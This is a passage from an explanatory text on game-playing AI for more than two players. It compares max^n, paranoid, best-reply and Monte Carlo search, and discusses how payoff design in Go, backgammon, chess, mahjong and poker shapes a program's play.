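Alpha-beta also prunes using limits from further up the tree, which can give the wrong answer with three players. In Korf's example, no score vector adds up to more than 9. Player 1 can take (5, 2, 2) or hand the choice to player 2. Player 2 can take (6, 1, 2) or hand the choice to player 3, who can take (2, 2, 5) or an ending X that the program has not yet examined.

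Player 3 can already get 5, so player 1 would get at most 4 from anything player 3 chooses. Player 1 has a certain 5, so X seems irrelevant. But X can change what player 2 does:

| X | Player 3 would choose | So player 2 chooses | So player 1 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | (2, 2, 5) | (2, 2, 5) | (5, 2, 2) |
| (3, 0, 6) | (3, 0, 6) | (6, 1, 2) | (6, 1, 2) |

In the second row, player 2 avoids X because player 2 would score nothing there, and chooses an ending that happens to suit player 1. A program that skipped X would miss this. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent rejects a result that is bad for the program only in favor of one that is at least as bad for it.

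Korf proved that shallow pruning is the best possible among methods that examine the tree in a fixed order and never return to a branch they have dropped. With 30 moves per position and ideal move ordering, it reduces the effective number of moves to about 6, close to alpha-beta's 5.5. On average, however, Korf found that it doesn't reduce the long-run growth of the search. Pruning requires two players' guaranteed scores to add up to the full total, which seldom happens when a third player also has a share. Sturtevant's lecture slides *Multi-Player Games* (2013) show that this never happens in three-player Hearts, except in cases that a simpler rule already covers.

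Later methods combine the limits of all the players. Sturtevant (2003), in *Last-Branch and Speculative Pruning Algorithms for Maxn*, reduced a six-move-deep search in Chinese Checkers from 1.2 million positions to 100,000. Speculative pruning gets around Korf's restriction by returning to a dropped branch if it turns out to matter. Both methods require a constant sum, so they don't help in general-sum games.

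### Assuming that everyone is an enemy

Paranoid search restores alpha-beta by treating all the opponents as a single player who wants to hurt the program. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) described this reduction to a two-player game. In the small game, player 2 would choose A because it leaves player 1 with 3, so player 1 stops and takes 5. The program doesn't need to examine B after seeing A.

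Some versions subtract the opponents' scores from the program's own. Stopping is then worth 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, A is worth −4 and B is worth 3, so player 1 still stops.

If the version that looks only at the program's own score can search to the end of the game, it guarantees the program at least the payoff it calculates, even if all the opponents work together. It's also fast. In 200 game trees from the three-player card game Sergeant Major, Sturtevant and Korf found that it examined a third as many positions as their best pruning method for max^n.

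The paranoid assumption is misleading when an opponent would have to give something up to do harm. Suppose B's payoffs were (8, 6, 0) instead, so that player 2 earns 6 from B and 5 from A. If player 2 wants points, max^n now correctly predicts B, and player 1 continues. Paranoid search still predicts A, even though player 2 would have to give up one point to reduce player 1's score by five.

Searching deeper can make this worse, because the supposedly allied opponents get more moves in which to do damage. *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* (Schadd and Winands) cites results for Rolit, a multi-player version of Othello. With three players on a 6×6 board, the first two players cannot guarantee themselves any points if their opponents unite against them, and the third can guarantee only one. A paranoid program that could search the entire game would often find all its moves equally hopeless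 and have no basis for choosing between them.

### Letting one opponent reply

Schadd and Winands's alternative, best-reply search (BRS), assumes that only one opponent moves between the program's turns. It considers every opponent's possible replies, picks the one that is worst for the program, and makes the other opponents pass.

In the small game, only player 2 gets to reply, so BRS gives the same result as paranoid search. The two methods differ when more than one opponent has a turn. Suppose player 1 can take a certain 5 points or try for 8, in which case players 2 and 3 could each take 2 points away. Paranoid search values the attempt at 4 and chooses the certain 5. BRS subtracts only one of the attacks, so it values the attempt at 6 and chooses it. That is a mistake if both opponents gain by attacking, but a good decision if one of them has a better move.

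With four players and 30 moves each, a full search considers 30³ = 27,000 sequences of replies between one of the program's turns and the next, while BRS considers only 90 single replies. In Schadd and Winands's experiments, BRS beat max^n in Chinese Checkers, Rolit and Focus (a game of stacking and capturing pieces). It also beat paranoid search in Chinese Checkers and Focus, and was about equal to it in Rolit.

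But many games don't allow a player to pass, so BRS can evaluate positions that could never arise. In a card game, for instance, the players who passed would have too many cards left. BRS also ignores opponents' moves that would help the program.

Esser, Gras and colleagues fixed the problem of illegal positions with BRS+, described in *Improving Best-Reply Search*. One opponent still chooses freely, but instead of passing, each of the others makes the legal move that a quick ranking rule puts first. In the example with two attackers, the attempt at 8 is worth 4 again if this rule makes the other opponent attack as well.

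In tests on Four-Player Chess, where the last player left on the board wins, BRS+ won 64 percent of games against max^n, 70 percent against paranoid search and 54 percent against BRS, with one second per move. It searched about six moves ahead on average, compared with four for paranoid search and three for max^n.

In direct matches, a ranking rule that favored capturing the searching player's pieces won 58 percent of games against one that favored valuable captures from any player. Esser and colleagues point out that BRS+ could play worse than the version that allows illegal positions if the rule selects moves that are worse than passing.

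### Averaging over what opponents might do

MCTS needs no special opponent model to run with several players, because each player can compare moves by its own entry in the averaged score vector, as in Petosa and Balch's program. But the averaging makes an assumption about how opponents choose between tied replies. Sturtevant's *Multi-Player UCT* works through examples for UCT, a common form of MCTS. When an opponent's replies are tied, the search divides its visits between them, and the position above them receives a mixture of their values.

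In the small game, UCT would visit A and B about equally often. The average after continuing would approach (5.5, 5, 1), so player 1 would continue. Unless it is programmed to average ties, max^n always returns one of the score vectors at the ends of the tree, so it never produces the value 5.5.

When two moves have the same average result, AlphaZero's selection rule visits them roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities, so the search result depends on those probabilities. If the policy head gives A 70 percent and B 30 percent, continuing is worth about 4.5 to player 1, who should stop. Self-play can teach the network how its own copies break ties, but an unfamiliar opponent may break them differently.

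Sturtevant also tested UCT in games of Chinese Checkers. With 250,000 positions per search, it won at least 92 percent of its games against each of two versions of max^n and two of paranoid search. Those programs evaluated positions using a table of how many moves a player would need to finish if alone on the board. The result therefore compares UCT's random play to the end of the game with a simple evaluation, and a good learned evaluation could change the ranking.

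### Cohen-Solal's comparison in 2026

Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, compared these methods using learned evaluations and introduced another, Unbounded Max^n. It uses max^n's rule for choosing moves but doesn't search every branch to the same depth. It repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the best-known move for each player in turn until reaching a position with no recorded continuations.
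2. Evaluate all the positions one move further on.
3. Pass the score vectors back up the path, with each player keeping the move that is best for itself.

When the search ends, ordinary Unbounded Max^n plays the move with the highest estimated payoff. Safe Unbounded Max^n instead plays the move that the search followed most often. A move that looked best for most of the search is less likely to have been chosen because of one bad estimate.

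When a search reaches the end of a game, Cohen-Solal's program compares results first by who won and only then by points. If the highest score wins the small game, player 2 wins after A and loses after B, which breaks the tie, so player 1 should stop. Player 2 could still be indifferent between two losing results when the difference matters a great deal to player 1.

The comparison used eight games for three or four players, including Blokus, in which players compete to fit pieces onto a board, and Quadrothello, a four-player version of Othello. For each game, Cohen-Solal trained 30 evaluation networks for ten days each. Each search method then played against opponents using ordinary max^n, in every seat and with many combinations of networks. Each method played 2,700 matches in each three-player game and 3,600 in each four-player game, with ten seconds per move.

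A win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Equal players do not average zero under this scoring, because most of them lose. If n players are equally strong and exactly one wins, each averages

1/n − (n − 1)/n = (2 − n)/n.

Multiplied by 100, as in Cohen-Solal's results, this average is −33 for three players and −50 for four. Draws and shared wins bring it closer to zero. The best benchmark for equal strength is therefore the score of max^n against opponents that also used max^n.

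| Game | Max^n | Safe Unbounded Max^n | Paranoid | BRS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadamazons | −45 | −40 | −39 | −37 |
| Blokus | −47 | −45 | −37 | −42 |
| Hey, That's My Fish! | −28 | 6 | −25 | −15 |
| Separed Teamhex | −13 | −10 | −9 | −12 |
| Quadrothello | −48 | −12 | −81 | −81 |
| Three-Player Hex | −4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Triinversion | −33 | 5 | −36 | −29 |
| Threehex | −32 | −24 | −24 | −24 |
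| Average | −32.7 | −16.5 | −33.5 | −32.6 |

The averages are slightly lower than the plain column means, apparently because four-player games have more matches and so carry more weight. Safe Unbounded Max^n finished 16 points above the benchmark. If draws were equally common, it won about 8 more games in every 100 than an equally strong player would have.

Most of this lead came from Hey, That's My Fish!, Quadrothello and Triinversion, where it was at least 34 points ahead of max^n. In the other five games, the lead was between 2 and 8 points. Paranoid search did best on Blokus. Its very poor result on Quadrothello pulled its average close to max^n's; over the other seven games, it was 4 or 5 points better than max^n. The danger of assuming that all opponents are united against the player therefore varies a lot from game to game.

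How the program chooses its final move seems to matter more than the new search method. Without the safe rule, Unbounded Max^n averaged −31.1, less than 2 points above ordinary max^n. Adding the safe rule, which plays the move the search followed most often instead of the one with the highest value, raised the average by almost 15 points.

When Cohen-Solal repeated the experiment with one second per move, Safe Unbounded Max^n was still the best on average. Ordinary max^n, which had been about level with paranoid search and BRS+, was now 4 to 5 points ahead of both. Cohen-Solal suggests that with so little time, the deeper searches of paranoid search and BRS+ no longer made up for their inaccurate assumptions about opponents.

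MCTS did poorly with ten seconds per move. Some programs evaluated batches of positions together, which MCTS can't do, so the fairest comparison is without batching. In that comparison, Safe Unbounded Max^n averaged −21.9, MCTS with the learned networks −49.8 and MCTS with random play −71.3. MCTS with random play was still the best method on Quadamazons, and Cohen-Solal infers that the networks for that game were poor. Poor evaluation also helps to explain Sturtevant's opposite result in Chinese Checkers, where the algorithms compared with UCT relied on a simple table.

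The experiment doesn't show how an AlphaZero-style program would have done, because the MCTS programs had no policy head to suggest moves. The evaluation networks also came from self-play with a form of max^n, which may have favoured searches in the max^n family. All the opponents used max^n, so max^n's assumption about them was largely correct.

The ranking of search methods can change with the set of opponents. In Esser and colleagues' Four-Player Chess experiments, the original BRS won 59 percent of games against paranoid search when only those two methods took part. When max^n was added, paranoid search came first with 42 percent of wins, and BRS had 38 percent. Paranoid search seems to have exploited max^n better than BRS did.

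### Promises and favours

All the searches so far assume that opponents choose moves to improve their own future payoffs or to hurt the program. People often also respond to how others have treated them. Suppose player 1 had either helped or attacked player 2 before the small game. Player 2 could return the favour with B or punish the attack with A, and its own score would be the same either way. Max^n would break this tie by the same rule whatever player 1 had done.

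Under backward induction, a player can reward or punish a rival's earlier behaviour only when choosing between moves that give that player the same score. A player will not do a favour that lowers its own score by even a fraction of a point, however well others have behaved. When a player who cannot win faces such a tie, choosing which rival to favour is an example of kingmaking. Many programs also store each position once, however the players reached it, which discards the history that a grateful or vengeful player would use.

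Promises have a similar problem. If A's payoffs were (3, 6, 2), player 2 would earn 6 from A and 5 from B. Player 2 would like to promise B so that player 1 continues and both do better than with (5, 4, 1). But once player 1 has continued, player 2 gains a point by breaking the promise. Max^n predicts this, so it has player 1 stop.

Luckhardt and Irani allow for agreements by treating a coalition as one player whose payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs. If players 1 and 2 form a coalition, stopping and A are each worth 9 to them and B is worth 13, so they choose B. However, the coalition has to be binding, and someone has to specify it before the search starts. Max^n can find a good plan for given partners, but it doesn't model how they came to trust each other.

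Repeating the game can make the promise believable. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one. Player 1 continues as long as player 2 has always played B, but stops in every later round if player 2 ever plays A. By keeping the promise, player 2 expects a total of 5/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 6 now and 4 in each later round, for a total of 6 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

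5 ≥ 6(1 − δ) + 4δ,

which means that δ must be at least ½.

This arrangement fails if both players know which round is the last. Player 2 would break the promise in the last round, so player 1 would stop there. Player 2 would then have nothing to lose by breaking it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A search that looks a fixed number of rounds ahead can wrongly reach the same conclusion even when the game has no known end. It can avoid this only if its estimates at the edge of the tree include the value of being trusted.

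An agent can also learn to compromise through repeated play, without searching a tree. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) proved that their learning agent, M-Qubed, earns at least its maximin payoff on average in the long run. When two copies play each other, their average payoffs approach the Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximises the product of the players' gains from reaching an agreement.

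## Choosing what to maximise: wins, draws, margins and ranks

The payoffs a search maximises limit how well it can play, and many games allow more than one choice of payoff. Go, for example, ends with a count of points, so a designer can reward the win, the winning margin or a mixture of the two. The choice changes how a program plays, even if the rules and the opponent stay the same.

### A safe win or a big one

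Near the end of a game, a Go program has two moves:

| Move | Result | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | wins by 1 for certain | 100% | 1 |
| Risky | wins by 20 with probability 90%, otherwise loses by 20 | 90% | 16 |

Suppose a risky move wins by 20 points with probability 0.9 and loses by 20 with probability 0.1, so its average margin is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points. A program that maximises its average margin chooses this move over a safe move with a higher chance of winning but a smaller average margin, while a program that maximises its chance of winning chooses the safe move.

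Maximising the margin conflicts with maximising the chance of winning only because the program is uncertain. If it could work out every line of play to the end, the move with the best guaranteed margin would also win whenever a win was possible. In practice MCTS averages over many continuations, so if it maximises the margin, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, as Morandin, Amato and colleagues point out in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*. The strongest Go programs have generally rewarded only the win.

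Maximising the chance of winning has drawbacks too. A program that is far ahead rates almost every move at close to 100 percent, so it gives points away and often wins narrowly. In a handicap game, it may start so far behind that it rates every move at close to zero. Morandin and colleagues add that earlier programs trained with a single komi, the bonus White receives for moving second. A network trained with a komi of 7.5 has no sound basis for playing with 6.5, which is also common.

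Rewarding the margin keeps a two-player game zero-sum, but rewarding each player's own score may not. If a game can end 30–29 or 40–45, the first player's margin is 1 or −5, so players rewarded for the margin prefer different endings. Players rewarded only for their own scores both prefer 40–45, because each scores more.

In Go, maximising your own score is nearly the same as maximising your margin over the opponent. Under Chinese rules a player scores one point for each stone on the board and each empty point it surrounds. If every point on a 19×19 board counts for one side or the other, the two scores before komi add up to 361. A player with s points then has a margin of 2s − 361, so maximising the score also maximises the margin.

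### Single and double wins in backgammon

This choice arose decades ago in backgammon, where an ordinary win is worth one point and a gammon, in which the loser has not taken any pieces off the board, is worth two. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned the game by self-play. Its network had four outputs, estimating the probability of an ordinary win and of a gammon for each side. Tesauro left out triple wins because they are rare.

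After each move, training pulled the estimates for the previous position towards those for the new one. At the end of the game it pulled them towards the actual result, coded as 1 for the output that matched and 0 for the other three. To choose a move, the program compared the positions it could reach by their average number of points:

E = w₁ + 2w₂ − l₁ − 2l₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the chances of a single and a double win, and l₁ and l₂ are the chances of a single and a double loss. The following numbers show how this can differ from maximising the chance of winning:

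| Move | Single win | Double win | Single loss | Double loss | Chance of winning | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Bold | 30% | 25% | 35% | 10% | 55% | 0.25 |

The bold move is better if the players pay each other a fixed amount per point after each game. In a match to a fixed total, the better move depends on the score. If both players need one more point, a double win is worth no more than a single one, so the quiet move is better. If the player needs two points and the opponent needs one, a double win wins the match, a single win ties the score and any loss loses the match. Between equally strong players, the quiet move then wins the match 0.6 × ½ = 30 percent of the time, and the bold move wins it 0.3 × ½ + 0.25 = 40 percent of the time.

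The same four probabilities are enough for all three calculations. A network that predicted only the average points would output 0.20 and 0.25, which give no information about the match.

Changing the weights afterwards has a limit, though, because the network learned its probabilities from games in which both sides maximised average points. A player who gains nothing extra from a double win would also play the later moves differently, so the forecasts would not quite match the game being played.

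### What a draw is worth

AlphaZero's single value for a chess position cannot distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning and losing. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, has a value head with three outputs instead: the probabilities of a win (w), a draw (d) and a loss (l), which add up to 1. The designer, or the user, can then choose the value t of a draw on a scale from −1 to 1:

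value = w − l + t · d.

With the usual t = 0, this is the average result that AlphaZero estimates. For example, a safe move might have probabilities (0.10, 0.88, 0.02) and a sharp one (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

| Value of a draw | Safe move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| −1, as bad as a loss | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0, halfway between | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1, as good as a win | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The sharp move and the safe move are almost equal under normal scoring. A player who must win the last round of a tournament should choose the sharp move, and one who needs only a draw should choose the safe one.

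In an Armageddon game, which some chess events use as a tie-break, a draw counts as a win for Black, so White's t is −1 and Black's is 1. The game is still zero-sum, and the program can still reverse the sign of the value at each turn. The same is true if an engine sets its own t to −0.2 to avoid early draws against a weaker opponent. The search then treats a draw as worth 0.2 to the opponent, which is reasonable if the opponent would welcome a draw. But if both players need a win, t is negative for both and the game is no longer zero-sum. The program then needs a separate draw value for each side, as it would under football's 3-1-0 points.

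Some engines display winning, drawing and losing chances without having such a value head. Stockfish calculates the three percentages from its ordinary evaluation, using a formula its developers fitted to past games.

### A winning chance for every bonus

Morandin and colleagues looked for a way to use the margin in Go without making it the reward. They started from Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero, and replaced its estimate of the winning chance with two numbers, α and β. Their program, SAI, uses these numbers to calculate the chance of winning if the player to move received x extra points:

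P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x))).

The komi k is positive if White is to move and negative if Black is to move. The first number, α, estimates the player's lead on the board, so α + k is the lead after komi. The curve passes through 50 percent at the bonus or penalty that would make the game even. The second number, β, sets how steep the curve is. At the end of a game β should be around 10, because one point can turn a certain loss into a certain win. At the start, between weak players on a full-sized board, it might be as low as 0.01.

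Two positions with the same chance of winning can have very different curves. For example, move A might leave the player 1 point ahead with β = 3, while move B might leave the player 6 points ahead with β = 0.5.

| Penalty | Chance of winning after A | Chance of winning after B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 95% |
| 1 point | 50% | 92% |
| 3 points | 0.2% | 82% |

A program that estimated only the winning chance could not choose between them. SAI can, using a setting called λ. Before each search, it finds the penalty that would move its current winning chance toward 50 percent by a fraction λ of the distance, where 0 means no change and 1 means all the way. It then values each position in the search by averaging P(x) over all penalties up to that size. If the largest penalty is 3 points, A averages 34 percent and B averages 90 percent. When the player is behind, SAI averages over bonuses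 instead.

The program fixes this range at the current position and doesn't adjust it further down the tree. Otherwise, a line in which the program blundered and fell behind would earn a bonus that made the blunder look less serious.

The method can still pass up a sure win. With the same 3-point range, the certain one-point win from the first example averages about 33 percent, because it remains a win only under penalties smaller than 1 point. The risky move averages 90 percent. SAI would choose the safe move only if the range were narrower than about 1.1 points, so λ determines how much safety the program gives up for points.

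Training a network to estimate both α and β is harder than training it to estimate one number, because a finished game has one komi and one winner, and many combinations of α and β give the same winning chance at that komi. Training requires games from the same position with different komis. Morandin and colleagues had the program return to positions in finished games and play on with a new komi, chosen so that the network's estimate gave both sides an equal chance of winning. Their first training runs did not match Leela Zero. Results improved steadily once they gave every position the same 2.5 percent chance of starting a new game.

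They tested the idea on a 7×7 board, where three personal computers could complete most runs in under a week. In five test positions, the winning chances from 13 SAI networks at the normal komi broadly agreed with those from 63 Leela Zero networks. One position contained a seki, a standoff in which both sides' stones survive. A network that misread it could be wrong by dozens of points, and the Leela Zero networks' winning chances spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The SAI networks also disagreed about the lead, but they gave a low β, about 0.57 on average, which marks the position as uncertain.

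Each test position also offered at least two winning moves. With λ at 0, the networks already chose the move with the larger margin more than 90 percent of the time in two of the five positions. In the other three, raising λ made them choose it more often. The board was too small to show whether SAI would win whole games by more against weaker opponents, so the evidence covers only its choice of moves.

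### KataGo's mixed objective

KataGo, a Go program that also learns by self-play, puts points directly into the payoff but limits how much they can count. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines its payoff for a final margin of x points as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rewards points, but it always stays between −c and c because the arctangent rises steeply near the centre x₀ and flattens on both sides. The board width b is 19 on a full-sized board. In KataGo's main training run, the weight c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 afterwards.

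With c at 0.4, a difference in points can change the payoff by at most 0.8, while a win and a loss differ by 2. Near the centre, one more point adds about 0.013 to the payoff and one more percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02. The program will therefore give up at most about two thirds of a percentage point of winning chance to gain a point.

At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts. Without this step, a program 60 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve, where a point is worth only about an eleventh as much as at the centre, so it would have little reason to avoid slack moves.

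The centre and the weight can decide between the safe and risky moves from the first example:

| Centre x₀ | Weight c | Safe: win by 1 | Risky: 90% win by 20, 10% lose by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.017 | 1.007 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.013 | 0.965 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.830 | 0.820 |

If the program expected to win by 16 points, a one-point win falls far short, and with the larger weight the program takes the gamble. With the smaller weight, the safe win rates slightly higher. These figures assume that the search has reached both endings of the risky line. For unfinished positions, KataGo averages the points term over a normal distribution, using the network's predicted mean and standard deviation for the margin.

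Predicting the score can help a program even if the score is not part of its objective. KataGo's network estimates who will own each point of the board and gives a probability to every possible final margin, 842 of them on the largest board. Wu trains the margin forecast with two losses. One rewards the probability placed on the exact margin, and the other compares cumulative probabilities, so a forecast that is wrong by 1 point is penalised less than one that is wrong by 30.

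Wu attributes the benefit to the final ownership showing which part of the board the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone doesn't reveal. In two-day training runs, removing the ownership and margin targets lowered KataGo's Elo rating from 1329 to 1139, a gap at which the stronger player wins about three games in four. Training with the targets was about 1.65 times as fast, the largest effect among the six components Wu removed. KataGo's payoff also depends on the margin forecast, so removing that forecast may have harmed its choice of moves as well as its learning. Wu did not test the payoff separately.

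KataGo is still in development, and its training site announced a new large network in April 2026. The default settings have changed in form since 2020. As of May 2024, the example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, gave winning a weight of 1.0 and split the points term into a static part with weight 0.10 and a dynamic part with weight 0.30, which still total 0.4. The dynamic part's centre now moves 20 percent of the way from the predicted margin towards zero, up to a cap, so a predicted lead of 15 points gives a centre of 12. A draw counts as half a win.

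Points usually matter little to KataGo's payoff. In a sample from *Analysis Engine*, the program's documentation for developers, the best move has a winning chance of 86.67 percent, which contributes 2 × 0.8667 − 1 = 0.733 to a total payoff of 0.751. Points add the remaining 0.018.

The same sample gives two estimates of the score. Black leads by 8.2 points, meaning that the game would be even if Black gave up that many, but Black wins by an average of 10.4 points in self-play. The documentation recommends the first estimate because KataGo does not simply maximise its score, which may bias the second. As with TD-Gammon, the forecasts depend on the players' objectives in the training games.

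According to KataGo's general description, the points term makes the program stronger in handicap games and leads to fewer slack moves in won endgames. Another feature also helps in handicap games. By default, the program uses the handicap to infer whether it is stronger or weaker than its opponent, and adjusts how safely or aggressively it plays.

The scale of the payoffs affects how much a search explores, so since 2021 KataGo has scaled its exploration bonus roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs it finds below each position.

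### When nobody can force a win

In a two-player game with no chance, no hidden information and no draws, one player can always force a win, and backward induction identifies which one. With three players, there may be no player who can force a win. In the position below, player 3 is about to make the last move and cannot win.

| Player 3's move | Final scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| L | (12, 9, 4) | player 1 |
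| R | (10, 13, 2) | player 2 |

Nobody can force a win here. Players 1 and 2 have no moves left, and player 3 can only choose which of them wins. This is kingmaking, in which a player who cannot win decides which other player does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 5 × 5 Multiplayer Go*, Driss, Arjonilla and colleagues (2024) use the established term "queer game" for a game with positions in which no player can force a win, and note that such positions encourage coalitions.

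If only winning counts, player 3 earns the same from L and R, so a max^n search has to break a tie and can easily predict the wrong move. If the payoffs are the points themselves, player 3 prefers 4 to 2 and plays L. Rewarding points gives a losing player a reason to prefer some moves over others, which makes its play easier to predict. Ties can still occur when two moves give player 3 the same number of points.

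It does change what the leading players want:

| Final scores | Player 1's own score | Player 1's lead over its best rival | Player 1's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 12, 2) | 11 | −1 | second |
| (10, 8, 7) | 10 | 2 | first |

A player who maximises its own score can choose a result that gives it more points but loses the game. This could not happen in two-player Go, because taking a point from the only opponent always improves the margin. With three players, taking a point from the leader adds as much to a player's own score as taking one from the player in last place, but it does more to help the player win.

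The lead over the best rival looks like a natural replacement for the two-player margin, but it is not constant-sum. In the two results above, the three players' leads add up to −10 and −3. The lead over the average rival does keep the sum at zero. If the scores always add up to 25, as they do when every point of a 5×5 board has an owner, a player with s points leads its average rival by

s − (25 − s)/2 = 1.5s − 12.5.

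Maximising this lead is therefore the same as maximising one's own score. The game is constant-sum, and a player can still do well while finishing second.

### Three-player Go on a 5×5 board

Driss and colleagues added a third player, Red, to Black and White. They first compared a reward for winning with a reward for points, and chose points to reduce the problem of queer games. They give no figures for this comparison.

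Their version of AlphaZero, like Petosa and Balch's program, has a network that evaluates the position for all three players. It gives each player a probability distribution over the 26 possible scores, from 0 to 25, instead of a single number. Training treats the final score as the correct answer among the 26. The program can calculate a player's average score from these probabilities, but it can't always calculate a player's chance of winning, because separate distributions don't show which scores occur together. For example, two players who each have an even chance of scoring 6 or 12 might always tie or never tie.

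Go normally lets a player pass, but the trained program began to pass in positions where it could still gain points, even though points were its reward. The researchers removed passing from the network's choices and allowed it only when a player had no legal moves, or only moves that filled its own eyes, the single empty spaces inside a group that protect it from capture. This stopped the early passes but didn't explain them. It may also have ruled out some good passes, for example in a seki, where the player who moves first can lose stones.

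They compared AlphaZero with Descent, a method related to the Unbounded Max^n search that Cohen-Solal tested. Descent repeatedly follows the best-looking moves to the end of the game. It has no policy head, predicts each player's score as a single number and trains on every position it explores, including those that never arose in the game. Each method trained for 120 hours and then played against two copies of UCT, an older tree search that uses random play. The table gives approximate average scores, with three UCT players as the baseline.

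| Seat | UCT | AlphaZero | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.5 | 16 | 12 |
| White | 7.1 | 10 | 12 |
| Red | 6.3 | 11 | 11 |

The baseline scores add up to 24.9, so the players owned almost every point at the end and the game was nearly constant-sum. Comparing these scores with an equal share of 8.3 points also shows the advantage of moving first. AlphaZero improved on UCT in all three seats, mostly during the first 60 hours. Descent gained about 5 points as White and as Red but little as Black, and it was still improving when training stopped.

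Matches between the two methods give a different picture. Here Black used one method, and White and Red both used another:

| Black | Against UCT | Against AlphaZero | Against Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 16.2 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| Descent | 12.7 | 12.1 | 11.9 |

AlphaZero took far more points than Descent from weak opponents, but slightly fewer than Descent when the two played each other. Driss and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero plays more aggressively and Descent is more balanced across the seats.

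AlphaZero's training may account for part of its success against UCT. To speed up the early stages, the researchers randomly replaced AlphaZero players with UCT players in its self-play games, with a probability that started at 50 percent and fell to 5 percent. AlphaZero had therefore practised against the same kind of opponent it was tested against, and may have learned to exploit UCT's mistakes. With three players, average points also don't determine how often each program won.

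### Points and places in mahjong

In Japanese mahjong, four players win and lose points over a series of rounds. Competitive play usually rewards players according to how their final totals rank, so the points from a single round matter only through their effect on the final order.

Suppose the four places are worth 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the players enter the last round with 38,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 12,000 points. The leader can defend, which loses 1,000 points but keeps first place, or attack. Attacking has a 50% chance of gaining 8,000 points and a 20% chance of losing 12,000 to the second player by discarding a tile that completes that player's hand. In the remaining 30% of cases, the scores don't change.

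| Leader's plan | Average change in points | Chance of finishing first | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | −1,000 | 100% | 3 |
| Attack | +1,600 | 80% | 2.6 |

A program that maximised the round's points would attack, while one that maximised its final payoff would defend. If the player in last place wins the round with a hand worth only 1,000 points, the game ends with that player still last. That player would do better to wait for a more valuable hand, even at the risk of losing more points.

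A fixed payoff for each place makes the game constant-sum, as long as the rules break ties. It also gives players who can no longer win a reason to compete for second or third place. This reduces kingmaking, though a player who is certain to finish last can still decide who wins.

Rewarding only the final places makes learning slow, since a good round can come early in a game that the player loses for other reasons. Suphx, a mahjong program that Microsoft researchers described in 2020, uses a second network to deal with this. After each round, the network predicts the final payoff Φ from the scores and the course of the game so far. The reward for round k is the change in that prediction:

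rₖ = Φₖ − Φₖ₋₁.

When the rewards for all the rounds are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the final payoff minus the initial prediction. If the leader gives up 1,000 points to get safely through a late round, the prediction might rise from 2.2 to 2.5, so the leader would receive a reward of 0.3 despite the lost points.

The researchers trained the prediction network on games between strong human players, so it estimates how much a lead is worth when players of that strength hold it. Suphx reached 10 dan on Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site where very few people have reached that rank.

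## Self-play with more than two players: poker and Diplomacy

A program trained by self-play has beaten professionals at six-player poker. In seven-player Diplomacy, a program trained the same way scored no better than an average player in games with people. Both games are constant-sum, since poker players win chips from each other and Diplomacy players divide a single point, so the total of the payoffs can't explain why the results differed.

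### Pluribus at a six-player table

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. In each of the four betting rounds, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, without using any human games. It used Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation, which samples hands instead of going through the entire game tree. Each iteration improves the strategy of one player:

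1. The program deals a hand and plays it out with the current strategies of all six players, which are random at the start.
2. It goes back to each of the chosen player's decisions and plays out the alternatives, including any later decisions they lead to.
3. It adds the difference between what each action would have earned and what the player earned on average to the regret for that action.
4. From then on, the player chooses actions with higher regret more often.

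The first iterations were less informative because all the players were acting almost at random, so early in the run Pluribus gave iteration T a weight of T. After 100 iterations, the first one counted for 1/5,050 of the total instead of 1/100.

To keep the game manageable, the program used at most 14 bet sizes for each decision and treated similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as identical. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

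Pluribus mostly used the blueprint in the first betting round. After that, it searched for a more detailed strategy during play. A chess program can give each position at the edge of its search a fixed value, but this fails when players have hidden information. For example, suppose the values in a rock-paper-scissors search are based on an opponent who plays each choice equally often. Every choice is then worth 0, so always playing rock scores as well as any other strategy, even though the opponent could beat it by switching to paper.

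Pluribus dealt with this by letting every player choose how to continue from the point where the search stopped, using either the blueprint or one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy then does badly, because opponents can switch to the continuation that exploits it. Before acting on its actual hand, the program also worked out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its cards.

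Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against professionals who had each won over a million dollars at poker. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

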